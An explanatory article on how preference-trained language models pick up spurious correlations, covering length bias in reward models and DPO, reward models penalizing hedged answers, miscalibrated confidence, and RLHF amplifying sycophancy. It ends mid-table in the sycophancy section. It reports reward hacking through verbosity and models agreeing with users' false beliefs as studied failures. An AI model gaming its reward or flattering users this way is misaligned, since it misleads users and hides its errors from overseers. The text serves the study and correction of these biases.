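# Spurious correlations between valued attributes in preference-trained language models

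## How models learn from preferences, and when a correlation is spurious

In preference training, a stage in building a language model, developers show people or another model two answers to the same prompt, record which one is preferred, and adjust the model being trained to write more answers like the preferred ones. Each judgment applies to a whole answer, which has many attributes, such as correctness, length, confidence, and warmth. When two attributes usually occur together in the preferred answers, training can reward one when the developers meant to reward the other. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) lists two well-known cases: reward models that favor longer answers even when they are no more helpful, and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of truth.

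Spurious correlations caused problems before models were trained on preference data. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) recounts how researchers trained translation and summarization systems to maximize word overlap with a reference text, and got clumsy text with high scores. Gehrmann describes such reward hacking as optimization for spurious correlations in the reward signal. Comparisons between whole answers replaced word overlap partly because no formula captures what makes a reply good. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) contrasts asking who the president is, which has a right answer, with asking which of two goldfish poems is better. Developers now combine preference training with instruction tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, and with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The order and weight of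 these stages vary between labs.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Each record of preference data contains a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Annotators often grade how strongly they prefer one answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce the grade to a binary label before training. The label does not record the annotator's reasons. Lambert points out that both answers may be wrong, in which case the label marks the less bad one.

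A reward model turns these labels into a score. Developers take a language model, add a small output layer that returns a single number, and fit it under the Bradley-Terry assumption, in which the chance of choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores s(A) and s(B):

P(A over B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score difference of 0 gives a preference probability of 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Training minimizes the average of −ln σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)) over all pairs.

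Reinforcement learning then trains the policy, the language model that writes the answers, to maximize the average of this score minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the KL divergence between the policy and the model it started from, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved. A larger β keeps them closer to their starting values. The optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(s/β), where s is the answer's score.

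*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which needs no separate reward model. DPO scores an answer as β times the logarithm of (the policy's probability of the answer ÷ the starting model's probability of it). It uses this score in the same Bradley-Terry loss, so it still fits a reward model implicitly. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the policy.

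### One hundred pairs

Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of answers and choose the longer one 80 times. A reward model that uses only length gives the longer answer in each pair a score of w and the shorter a score of 0. Its total loss, −80 ln σ(w) − 20 ln(1 − σ(w)), is smallest when σ(w) = 0.8, which gives w = ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. The model then agrees with the annotators on 80% of pairs and has an average loss of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss, even though it has no information about quality.

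Policy training can then turn a moderate tendency into a near-certainty. If a starting model writes a long answer and a short one equally often, the best policy under the formula above with β = 1 writes the long answer four times as often as the short one, which matches the labels. With β = 0.5 the odds are 16 to 1, and with β = 0.1 they are about a million to 1. DPO leads to the same odds if it learns only the preference for length. Best-of-N with a score that rises with length always returns the longest sample. The optimization works correctly in all these cases, so whether the result is a problem depends on why the annotators chose the longer answers.

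### The intervention test

The natural way to tell whether an attribute is causal or spurious is to change it in an answer, hold the rest fixed, and ask whether the preference should change. The two versions of the answer form a counterfactual pair. The attribute is causal if the preference should change, and spurious if it should not change on any prompt. Many attributes are partly informative because they contribute to quality in some settings and merely accompany it in others.

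Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) formalize the test in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. In their model, the true reward depends only on the question and the causal attributes, so the spurious attributes add no information about the reward once those are known. They also assume that if someone repeated the whole process with other annotators and other answer-writing models, the link from causal attributes to reward would stay the same, while the correlations with spurious attributes might change. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) applies this idea to the reward model, whose score should not change when only non-causal attributes do.

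The word "should" in this test refers to the quality of an answer, rather than the label an annotator gives it. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) define a related quantity, the average change in people's actual preferences when one attribute differs and the others match. If an annotator always picks the longer of two equally informative answers, length has a real causal effect on the label but doesn't make the answer better. An attribute can therefore be causal for the label and spurious for quality.

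Whether length is a spurious attribute depends on what is held fixed. Adding a missing step to a proof makes the answer longer and better, but also more complete. Between equally complete answers, the extra words in the longer one are usually padding. Srivastava and colleagues accordingly give length as an example of a spurious attribute, as does *Factored Causal Representation Learning*, but this seems too strong because length is partly informative. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe that the best degree of conciseness differs between summaries and creative writing. A 600-word summary of a 700-word article is a bad summary, however accurate, and a reward model that ignored length would miss this.

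Politeness is also partly informative about a response's quality. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes quality as a set of attributes whose weights depend on the comparison. On a factual question, accuracy should far outweigh politeness, so a polite wrong answer should generally lose to a blunt correct one. When two replies to an upset customer are equally correct, the more polite one can rightly be preferred.

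Hedging can improve an answer or make it worse. Adding "probably" makes an answer more accurate when the evidence leaves the question open, but it weakens a statement such as "Paris is the capital of France". Isolating the effect of hedging therefore requires holding the claim and the evidence for it fixed. Any single weight for hedging, positive or negative, will be wrong on some prompts.

Changing one attribute of a real text usually changes others too. Srivastava and colleagues call the ideal counterfactual answer intractable, so they approximate it by prompting a language model to alter one attribute and change the others as little as possible. Even then, other attributes change. Rewriting an answer for clarity, for example, can also change its length.

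### Four sources of correlation

An attribute can come to predict the label by several routes, and the remedy depends on the route.

Some attributes naturally occur together. In two examples from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, complete answers are rarely succinct because they often need elaboration, and professional topics tend to come with a formal tone. Better annotators would not help, because the unusual combinations are rare unless someone writes them deliberately.

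Other correlations come from the answers that developers sample for labelling. Lambert reports that the makers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, independently took their chosen answers from Qwen 3 32B and their rejected answers from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. The label then matches the model that wrote the answer, so any trait that distinguishes the two models, such as accuracy or a favorite phrase, also predicts the label. The same can happen in a single pair. To illustrate training on precise instructions, Lambert had a model write one goldfish poem in which every sentence starts with "g" and another without that rule. The pair is meant to teach rule-following, but Lambert also found the second poem weaker, so the pair also teaches the model to prefer better poetry.

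Annotators introduce correlations through their own judgement. Lambert names verbosity, formatting habits, sycophancy and prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer has an outsized influence on the choice. Model judges are biased too. GPT-4, for example, favors long answers and answers that resemble its own. New answers from a different model would not remove these biases, because they come from the judge.

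The remaining source is what the model learned before preference training. A reward model is built from a language model, and its score depends on features formed from earlier training text. If those features combine confident phrasing with correctness, a small output layer will have difficulty separating the two. Biases could arise this way, but building reward models from language models does not show that any particular bias does. The dependence itself is clear in experiments by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, who left the language model Llama-3-8B unchanged and trained only a small network on its internal representations of the text. The reward model could therefore use only the information that those representations captured.

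### Why labels alone often cannot settle the matter

The annotators may have preferred the longer answer in 80 of the 100 pairs because they judged only correctness and the longer answer happened to be correct in those 80. Or they may have ignored correctness and favored length. In the first case, length deserves no weight. In the second, it explains the labels but still doesn't indicate quality. Distinguishing the two cases requires pairs in which the shorter answer is known to be the correct one, but the labels don't record which answer is correct. A reward model has the full text, but correctness is often hard to determine from it, while length is trivial to extract.

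Kobalczyk and van der Schaar formalize the difficulty by treating preference collection like a drug trial. The prompt with its two answers is the treatment, and the label is the outcome. Every annotator has a potential preference for every possible pair, but the data include preferences only for the few pairs the annotator saw. Inferring the rest from observed labels is safe under three assumptions. First, the recorded label must be the annotator's preference for that pair. Second, no hidden factor may influence both which pairs an annotator sees and which answers that annotator prefers (unconfoundedness). Third, every combination of prompt and answers must have some chance of appearing (positivity).

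Opportunistic data collection easily violates unconfoundedness. In one example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like detailed answers of that kind. When their choices are pooled with everyone else's, the jargon itself appears to make people prefer an answer. The risk arises whenever people judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Lambert mentions a related open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, of whether someone other than the prompt's writer should label the answers to avoid sycophancy.

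Positivity cannot realistically hold for raw text, because almost every answer is unique. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited set of attributes captures everything that affects the preference, and require only that every combination of those attributes can occur. If two attributes always move together, no amount of data will separate their effects. If they nearly always move together, separating their effects takes a very large amount of data. For two normally distributed attributes with correlation ρ, the share of answer pairs in which they favor different answers is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, and only these pairs show which attribute carries more weight.

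The researchers tested this consequence on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose answers have separate ratings for truthfulness and instruction-following. They replaced the original preferences with labels generated by a known rule that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. They then trained reward models on sets of 15,000 pairs, varying the correlation between the two attributes across sets. They evaluated the models on one test set with the same correlation as the training data and another containing only pairs in which the attributes disagreed.

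| Correlation in training | Share of disagreeing pairs, by the formula | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, disagreeing pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Some of the drop is not due to correlation. Even at zero correlation, the drop on disagreeing pairs is 4.8 points, probably because opposing attributes leave a smaller difference in total reward. It roughly doubles, to 9.8 points, at a correlation of 0.9. Both attributes were causal in this experiment, so a reward model can confuse two things that people really do value. The setting is plausible, since the two ratings correlate at 0.63 across all of UltraFeedback.

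Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this a statistical problem rather than a failure of identification. None of the correlations was perfect, so unlimited data would in principle recover the right weights. But developers have limited data, and the usual check, accuracy on familiar pairs, gives them little warning. As the training correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on familiar pairs fell by only 1.7 points, while accuracy on disagreeing pairs fell by 6.7.

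Accuracy on unfamiliar data seems to be the better predictor of what a policy will do. In simulated robot tasks, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.92 between a policy's success and its reward model's accuracy under distribution shift, where attributes combine differently than in training. In the paper's method, annotators write down why they preferred one option, which gives some of the information that a label alone leaves out. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also recommend collecting such reasons, along with pairs of answers that differ in a single attribute.

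## Length and helpfulness

People comparing two answers choose the longer one somewhat more often. In Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data (HH), a public set of human comparisons between chatbot answers, chosen answers average 79.6 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and rejected answers average 75.7. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports these figures and the results of training a model on the same comparisons with DPO. The model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data, even though the chosen answers were only 5% longer than the rejected ones.

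### How much of the improvement was length

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on the HH data and used it to score 4,000 answers from a model that had not yet gone through preference training. Scores rose with length. They call the relationship strong, but the rank correlations in their appendix are modest, ranging from 0.18 to 0.39 depending on the underlying language model.

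Even a modest correlation between length and reward can matter once a policy is trained on that reward. Reinforcement learning on the HH reward made one model's answers about a third longer. In a separate test on summaries, Shen and colleagues trained models with and without the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the summaries were more than four times as long, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter ones 58% to 42%, even though it usually favors longer text.

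To remedy this, they jointly trained two reward models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 560 million. They added noise to the small model's input so that it could learn little beyond length. The loss applied to the two models' combined score, so the small model could account for the length preference while the large one learned the rest. They then discarded the small model. The large model's correlations with length fell only to between 0.14 and 0.24.

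In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) investigated how much of the benefit of preference training came from longer answers. They trained policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions, with upvotes as the labels. RLCD contains dialogues in which a model was told to be helpful when writing the chosen answer and not to be when writing the rejected one.

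They sorted the answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward within each bin. If training improves something other than length, reward should rise within the bins. If training only makes answers longer, the answers move into higher-scoring bins while the average reward in each bin stays about the same.

| Data | Average tokens, before and after | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
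|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT probably overstates the role of length, because few answers from before and after training fell into the same length bins. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the answers closer to their original length, the share was 15%. The figure for Stack is high because those answers were already near the maximum length and had little room to grow.

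The last two columns come from a second experiment, in which Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with 1 − |length/L − 1|. This reward depends only on an answer's length and is highest at a target length L. A panel of language-model judges then compared each trained policy with the model it started from. On all three datasets, policies trained with the length-only reward did about as well as those trained with the learned one.

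One of the controls indicates that training for length also changed something else that the judges valued. Taking the longest of eight samples from the WebGPT starting model gave answers of 141 tokens, which won only 48% of comparisons. The policy trained on length alone wrote shorter answers, of 118 tokens, but won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty is responsible, because it discourages easy ways of filling space, such as repetition, and may push the policy toward more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the win rate fell from 56% to 53% on WebGPT and from 64% to 51% on RLCD.

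The reward models were much more sensitive to length than the labels were. Always picking the longer answer agreed with the labels on only 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs, but the correlation between reward and length among eight answers to the same prompt was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. Singhal and colleagues tracked each training pair over several passes through the data and found that the models never became confident about most of them. The models became confident mostly about pairs in which the longer answer had won, and when they were confidently wrong, the shorter answer had usually won.

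Balancing the data, so that longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of gap, had a different result on each dataset:

- On WebGPT it removed the correlation, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to a coin toss. The reward model had apparently learned little besides length.
- On RLCD the correlation barely moved, from 0.67 to 0.62.
- On Stack the correlation disappeared and accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, but the resulting policy was better. Its answers averaged 148 tokens and beat the 257-token answers of the standard policy 57% of the time.

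Changes to the reinforcement-learning stage, such as a larger KL penalty, often reduced the growth in length but never prevented it. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward made training fail on two of the three datasets.

### Three corrections

The first correction puts length into a part of the reward model that developers can throw away. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, give the reward model two output layers, or heads, which read the same internal features. One produces a quality score Q and the other a length score R. The training loss has three parts:

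- The usual Bradley-Terry loss, applied to the sum Q + R, so that the two heads together explain the labels.
- A length term, |corr(Q, length)| − corr(R, length), calculated on each batch of answers. It is lowest when Q has no correlation with length and R has a perfect one.
- A term that pushes the two heads' weight vectors toward being perpendicular, so that they draw on different features.

Setting all the quality head's weights to zero would satisfy the last two terms, so Chen and colleagues fix the size of the weights. After training, they drop R and use only Q to train the policy. On OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked, Q's correlation with length was −0.03, and its accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. Eight students compared policies that wrote answers of similar length and preferred those trained on Q to those trained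 with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

DPO has no separate reward model and so has no head to discard. Park and colleagues instead charge the policy α for every token it writes. With this charge, the optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^((s − α × length)/β), where s is the answer's true score. Solving for s gives

s = β ln(policy probability ÷ starting probability) + α × length + a constant for the prompt.

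The constant cancels when this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry loss, which leaves

−ln σ(d + α × (length of chosen − length of rejected)),

where d is the difference between DPO's ordinary scores for the two answers. The new term changes how much the policy learns from each pair. At the start of training d is 0, and every pair in ordinary DPO pulls on the policy with a strength of 0.50. With α = 0.01, a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer pulls with a strength of only 0.27, because length already accounts for part of the label. A pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter pulls with a strength of 0.73.

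Park and colleagues tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 as the judge. When they matched models by average length, the corrected ones had win rates close to 20% higher on HH and close to 15% higher on summaries. Ordinary DPO nearly doubled answer length within the first tenth of a pass through the HH data, and its win rate peaked at that point. The corrected model kept improving through two passes and finished with a higher win rate and answers about half as long.

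Their experiments help explain why a 5% difference grew so much. DPO implies a score for any answer. This score had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on answers the trained policy wrote. A developer who looked for length bias only in the training data would have missed it. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds a compatible explanation, attributing part of the problem to DPO's loss, which it proves is sensitive to length. Its correction changes how an answer's probability enters the loss, and shortened outputs by 10% to 40%.

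Both the two-head model and the token charge treat the relationship between reward and length as linear. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, measure the shape of that relationship before correcting for it. They train an ordinary reward model without removing its length bias, then fit a curve to the bias by training a small network to predict the reward from an answer's length alone. They then resume training the reward model with an extra term that penalizes any correlation between its scores and the curve's predictions. They alternate between training the two networks, eight steps each, to update the curve as the reward model changes.

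The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, in some cases dipping slightly. If that shape is typical, a constant per-token penalty overcorrects for length in long answers, because the penalty keeps increasing after the bias levels off.

The table below compares the corrections by splitting the test pairs by which answer was longer. The last column is calculated from the two before it and the share of pairs in which annotators chose the longer answer, which was 66% in OpenAssistant and 58% in HH.

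| Reward model and test data | Accuracy, chosen answer longer | Accuracy, chosen answer shorter | How often the model picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, OpenAssistant | 86.8% | 39.3% | 78% |
| Two heads, OpenAssistant | 82.4% | 45.4% | 73% |
| Uncorrected, HH | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% |
| Two heads, HH | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% |
| Fitted curve, HH | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% |

The two-head model still picks the longer OpenAssistant answer more often than the annotators did, and it is wrong in most pairs where they chose the shorter one. This seems to conflict with the correlation of −0.03, probably because the correlation pools answers to many prompts, while each test pair compares two answers to the same prompt. The fitted-curve model picks the longer answer about as often as the annotators did, but whether it should match them depends on how much they overvalued length themselves.

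### Length-controlled win rates

The same bias affects evaluation. AlpacaEval, a common benchmark, scores a model by its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge such as GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to a fixed reference answer. Park and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which models' win rates correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in their answers. A developer could therefore raise a model's ranking by making it wordier.

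The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the effect of answer length on a judge's verdicts. A regression predicts the verdicts partly from the difference in length between the two answers. Setting that difference to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would have won if the answers had been equally long.

Adjusting for length can change which method looks better. Zhao and colleagues labeled data for DPO with several reward models, including an ordinary one and one with a simple length penalty. With the Qwen2.5-7B model, the penalty raised the plain win rate from 61.7% to 62.9% but lowered the length-controlled rate from 58.6% to 57.7%. Differences of about one point may be noise. The fitted-curve method scored highest on both measures, at 67.3% and 62.2%, with answers of 174 tokens instead of 254.

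Chen and colleagues compare methods at the same average answer length instead of using the regression. To do this, they train many policies with different settings and plot each one's score against its average answer length. This takes far more computation, but it doesn't depend on a statistical model of the judge.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Bias After Another* that length-controlled win rates rely on a regression fitted across the whole benchmark, while the effect of length can differ from prompt to prompt. These win rates are useful for ranking systems, but are a weaker guide to whether a reward model will choose well among several answers to one question.

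### Newer reward models that penalize verbosity

By 2026, developers had spent several years removing length bias from their training data. To see what bias remained, Fein and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because adding words to a correct solution does not make its answer more correct. They had a language model attempt each problem 100 times, then sampled one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution with more explanation and the same final answer, raising the average length of the correct solutions to 477 words.

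Five reward models scored the solutions. If length has no influence, a reward model should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution is concise or verbose.

| Reward model | Prefers concise correct to incorrect | Prefers verbose correct to incorrect | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
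| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

The oldest model, DeBERTa, has the classic bias toward longer solutions. It cannot distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, and its 83.7% accuracy when the correct solution is verbose comes from length alone. The four newer models are biased toward shorter solutions. They still prefer the correct solution in most pairs, but they choose the wrong one in 29% to 44% of pairs when the correct solution is verbose, compared with 15% to 25% when it is concise.

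Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they did not compare otherwise identical models trained on curated and uncurated data.

The newer models seem to penalize mainly deliberate padding, not length itself. When they scored 64 ordinary solutions to each problem, none deliberately lengthened, the correlation between reward and length was between −0.02 and 0.03. On open-ended AlpacaEval prompts, three of the four models still slightly favored longer answers. Some penalty for padding is reasonable, but it should not be large enough to rank a padded correct solution below a wrong one.

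Any mistakes introduced by the rewriting probably explain little of the drop in scores, because removing a length-related direction from the AllenAI model's internal activations raised its accuracy on the verbose solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%.

### When the prompt calls for a long answer

The school mathematics test gives clear results because its extra words are useless by design, so it cannot show how a correction behaves on prompts where length is partly informative. Zhao and colleagues note that people often rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a brief, vague one, and that some users explicitly ask for detail. The length-only experiment of Singhal and colleagues also suggests that writing more can improve an answer. A policy that had to write more while staying close to its starting model produced answers that judges preferred for reasons beyond their length.

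If quality really does rise with length on some prompts, a correction that forces their correlation to zero removes part of the quality signal. A fixed penalty per token has the same flaw. With a penalty of α = 0.01 per token, an answer that needs 300 extra tokens must be better by 3 units of reward to score as well as a shorter one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would prefer an answer that much better 95% of the time. The penalty is the same for a yes-or-no question as for a request for a detailed travel plan.

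Some evidence suggests that corrections that ignore the prompt go wrong in practice. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the scores of a trained reward model, using the trend among answers of similar length to estimate how much of each score is due to length. Fein and colleagues tested this method on five reward models. Across all AlpacaEval prompts together, it reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the average rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and the correlation was now negative for four of the five models. The adjustment also lowered average accuracy from 62.1% to 61.2% when the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to a mathematics problem.

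Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that earlier corrections made reward models less accurate because they did not account for the legitimate influence of length. Their method first analyzes the prompt and then weights the reward accordingly, so the correction can be weaker where a long answer is appropriate. They report less unnecessary verbosity and better answers overall.

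Their criticism clearly fits the balancing experiments of Singhal and colleagues, which lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points. It fits the later methods less obviously. The two-head model lost about one point overall on OpenAssistant, and the fitted-curve model lost 0.4 points with one base model and gained 0.9 with another. But these small net changes combine a gain on pairs where annotators chose the shorter answer with a loss on pairs where they chose the longer one. On the longer-answer pairs, the fitted-curve model lost 7 points with one base model and 12 with the other.

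Zhao and colleagues regard that loss as the removal of a shortcut, while Bu and colleagues' view implies that some of what is lost is real information about quality. The labels alone are not enough to tell which view is right. Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, generate counterfactual pairs that separate content from wordiness and use them to train reward models. Similar pairs for prompts that clearly need long answers could show how much useful information a length correction removes.

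## Confidence and agreement as substitutes for correctness

Checking whether an answer is correct takes effort, and often knowledge that the annotator lacks. Annotators therefore rely partly on signs of correctness, such as a confident tone or agreement with what they already believe. These signs often accompany correct answers, but if a policy learns to produce them even when its answers are wrong, its mistakes become harder to notice. The problem can come from the labels, the reward model or the optimization, and the remedy depends on the source.

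### Annotators miss errors in assertive answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested human labels directly in an early experiment. The researchers had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in different tones. One instruction asked for an authoritative, persuasive answer, and another asked for a cautious, uncertain one, as if the writer did not know the topic. Annotators could not see these instructions. One group of crowdworkers marked specific errors, and another rated overall quality from 1 to 5. Tone might also affect the number of real errors, so the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves.

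The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers with an ordinary tone, while the researchers found fewer. Hosking and colleagues noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

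The fault is in the labels, and asking annotators to focus on accuracy may not remove it, since these crowdworkers had already been asked directly about factual errors. Their general impression of an answer also affected their judgments. When Hosking and colleagues showed them answers written for a different prompt, the crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors and contradictions, which do not depend on the prompt.

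Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, but the correlation doesn't establish that assertiveness caused the higher ratings, because good answers may sound more assertive. Besides changing the tone, the cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, although Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals when they compared errors.

"Human Feedback is not Gold Standard" gives only preliminary evidence that preference training makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality. The two models differ in many other ways, so preference training may not be the cause.

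### Reward models penalize hedging

Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models have a similar bias. For a reward model that is able to judge the question, they propose this ranking:

correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

A hedge should lower a correct answer's score, but never below that of a wrong answer. A wrong answer should score higher with a hedge than without one, because the reader at least gets a warning.

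The test used questions from four datasets covering mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. Direct answers began "The answer is", and hedged answers began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The two versions were otherwise identical, which makes them unusually clean counterfactual pairs. The first two columns below are unweighted averages over the four datasets.

| Reward model | Prefers hedged wrong to direct wrong | Prefers hedged correct to direct wrong | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged |
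|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 points |

All five models usually preferred the direct wrong answer to the hedged wrong one. The only exception was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with plausible wrong answers, where it preferred the hedged version 63% of the time. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, and three of the models then chose the direct wrong answer more often than the hedged correct one. DeBERTa's accuracy fell the least, probably because it could barely identify correct answers to begin with.

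Fein and colleagues also compared each reward model's preference for directness on questions it had ranked correctly and on questions it had ranked wrongly, where a sensible preference would be much weaker. On average, the four newer models preferred the direct version of a correct answer 95% to 99% of the time on questions they had ranked correctly, and still 74% to 94% of the time on those they had ranked wrongly.

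The researchers then removed the average difference between hedged and direct answers from the models' internal activations. The two ranges became 63% to 72% and 33% to 48%, and the accuracy penalty nearly disappeared. The reward models evidently had some information about when directness was justified, but a general preference for directness outweighed it. At least part of the problem is therefore in how the reward models turn their features into scores, even if biased labels originally caused it.

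### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reward models also favor answers with high numerical confidence scores. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) used answers from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. They made two versions of each answer, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and one with a score from 0 to 3. The models consistently preferred the high-confidence version, whether people had chosen or rejected the original answer.

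Ordinary preference data rarely contain such scores, so the reward models probably did not learn this preference directly from the labels. It may have carried over from their earlier training on text, or they may have extended a preference for confident wording to numbers. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Leng and colleagues propose two corrections. The first, PPO-M, gives the reward model further training on four versions of each pair. It learns to score a chosen answer higher with high confidence than with low, and a rejected answer higher with low confidence than with high. The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during policy training. It removes the confidence statement, scores the bare answer as r, and compares r with a running average a of recent scores. The policy then receives

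r + 2 × (r − a) × (c − 0.5),

where c is its stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer scores 1 above the average, a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to the reward and a confidence of 0.1 subtracts 0.8. For an answer that scores 1 below the average, these adjustments are reversed.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B answering common-sense questions directly. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Separation is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.50 is equivalent to guessing.

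| Training | Calibration error | Separation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 21% | 0.59 | 72% |
| PPO, no requests for confidence | 17% | 0.58 | 76% |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 22% | 0.51 | 77% |
| PPO-M | 12% | 0.56 | 77% |
| PPO-C | 5% | 0.58 | 77% |

Calibration worsened when training included requests for confidence and used the uncorrected reward, which is consistent with optimization exploiting the reward model's bias. Both corrections greatly reduced calibration error, but neither made confidence better at separating correct answers from wrong ones than it had been before preference training. The corrections seem mainly to have lowered the model's overall confidence to match its accuracy.

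PPO-M and PPO-C also depend on the judgments they are meant to correct. PPO-M treats a chosen answer as deserving high confidence, and PPO-C does the same for an answer with an above-average score. If annotators chose a wrong answer because it sounded assertive, PPO-M teaches the reward model to favor high confidence in that mistake.

### When optimization increases agreement

Agreement with a user's false belief can grow in the same way. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out exactly when this happens. They start from the optimal policy for a reward s, which weights each answer's probability under the starting model by w = e^(s/β). A smaller β moves the policy further from the starting model.

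Let g be any measurable behavior. Its average after training is the average of g × w under the starting model, divided by the average of w. Subtracting the original average of g gives their theorem:

change in average g = Cov(g, w) / average of w

The covariance and the average are both taken over the starting model's answers to a single prompt. The average of w is always positive, so training increases a behavior exactly when it covaries positively with the exponentiated reward under the starting model. Best-of-N follows a similar rule, in which the change equals N times the covariance between g and U^(N−1), where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given answer.

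For sycophancy, g is 1 if an answer endorses the user's false claim and 0 if it corrects the claim. Agreement then increases if agreeing answers have a higher average w than corrections. Under weak optimization, w is close to 1 + s/β, so agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections.

Suppose a user believes that muscle turns into fat without exercise, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time. Every answer that agrees scores 1. In one version, every correction scores 0. In the other, one correction in ten is excellent and scores 3, while the rest score 0.

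| Optimization | Agreement if all corrections score 0 | Agreement if one correction in ten scores 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| β = 2 | 29% | 23% |
| β = 1 | 40% | 19% |
| β = 0.5 | 65% | 4% |

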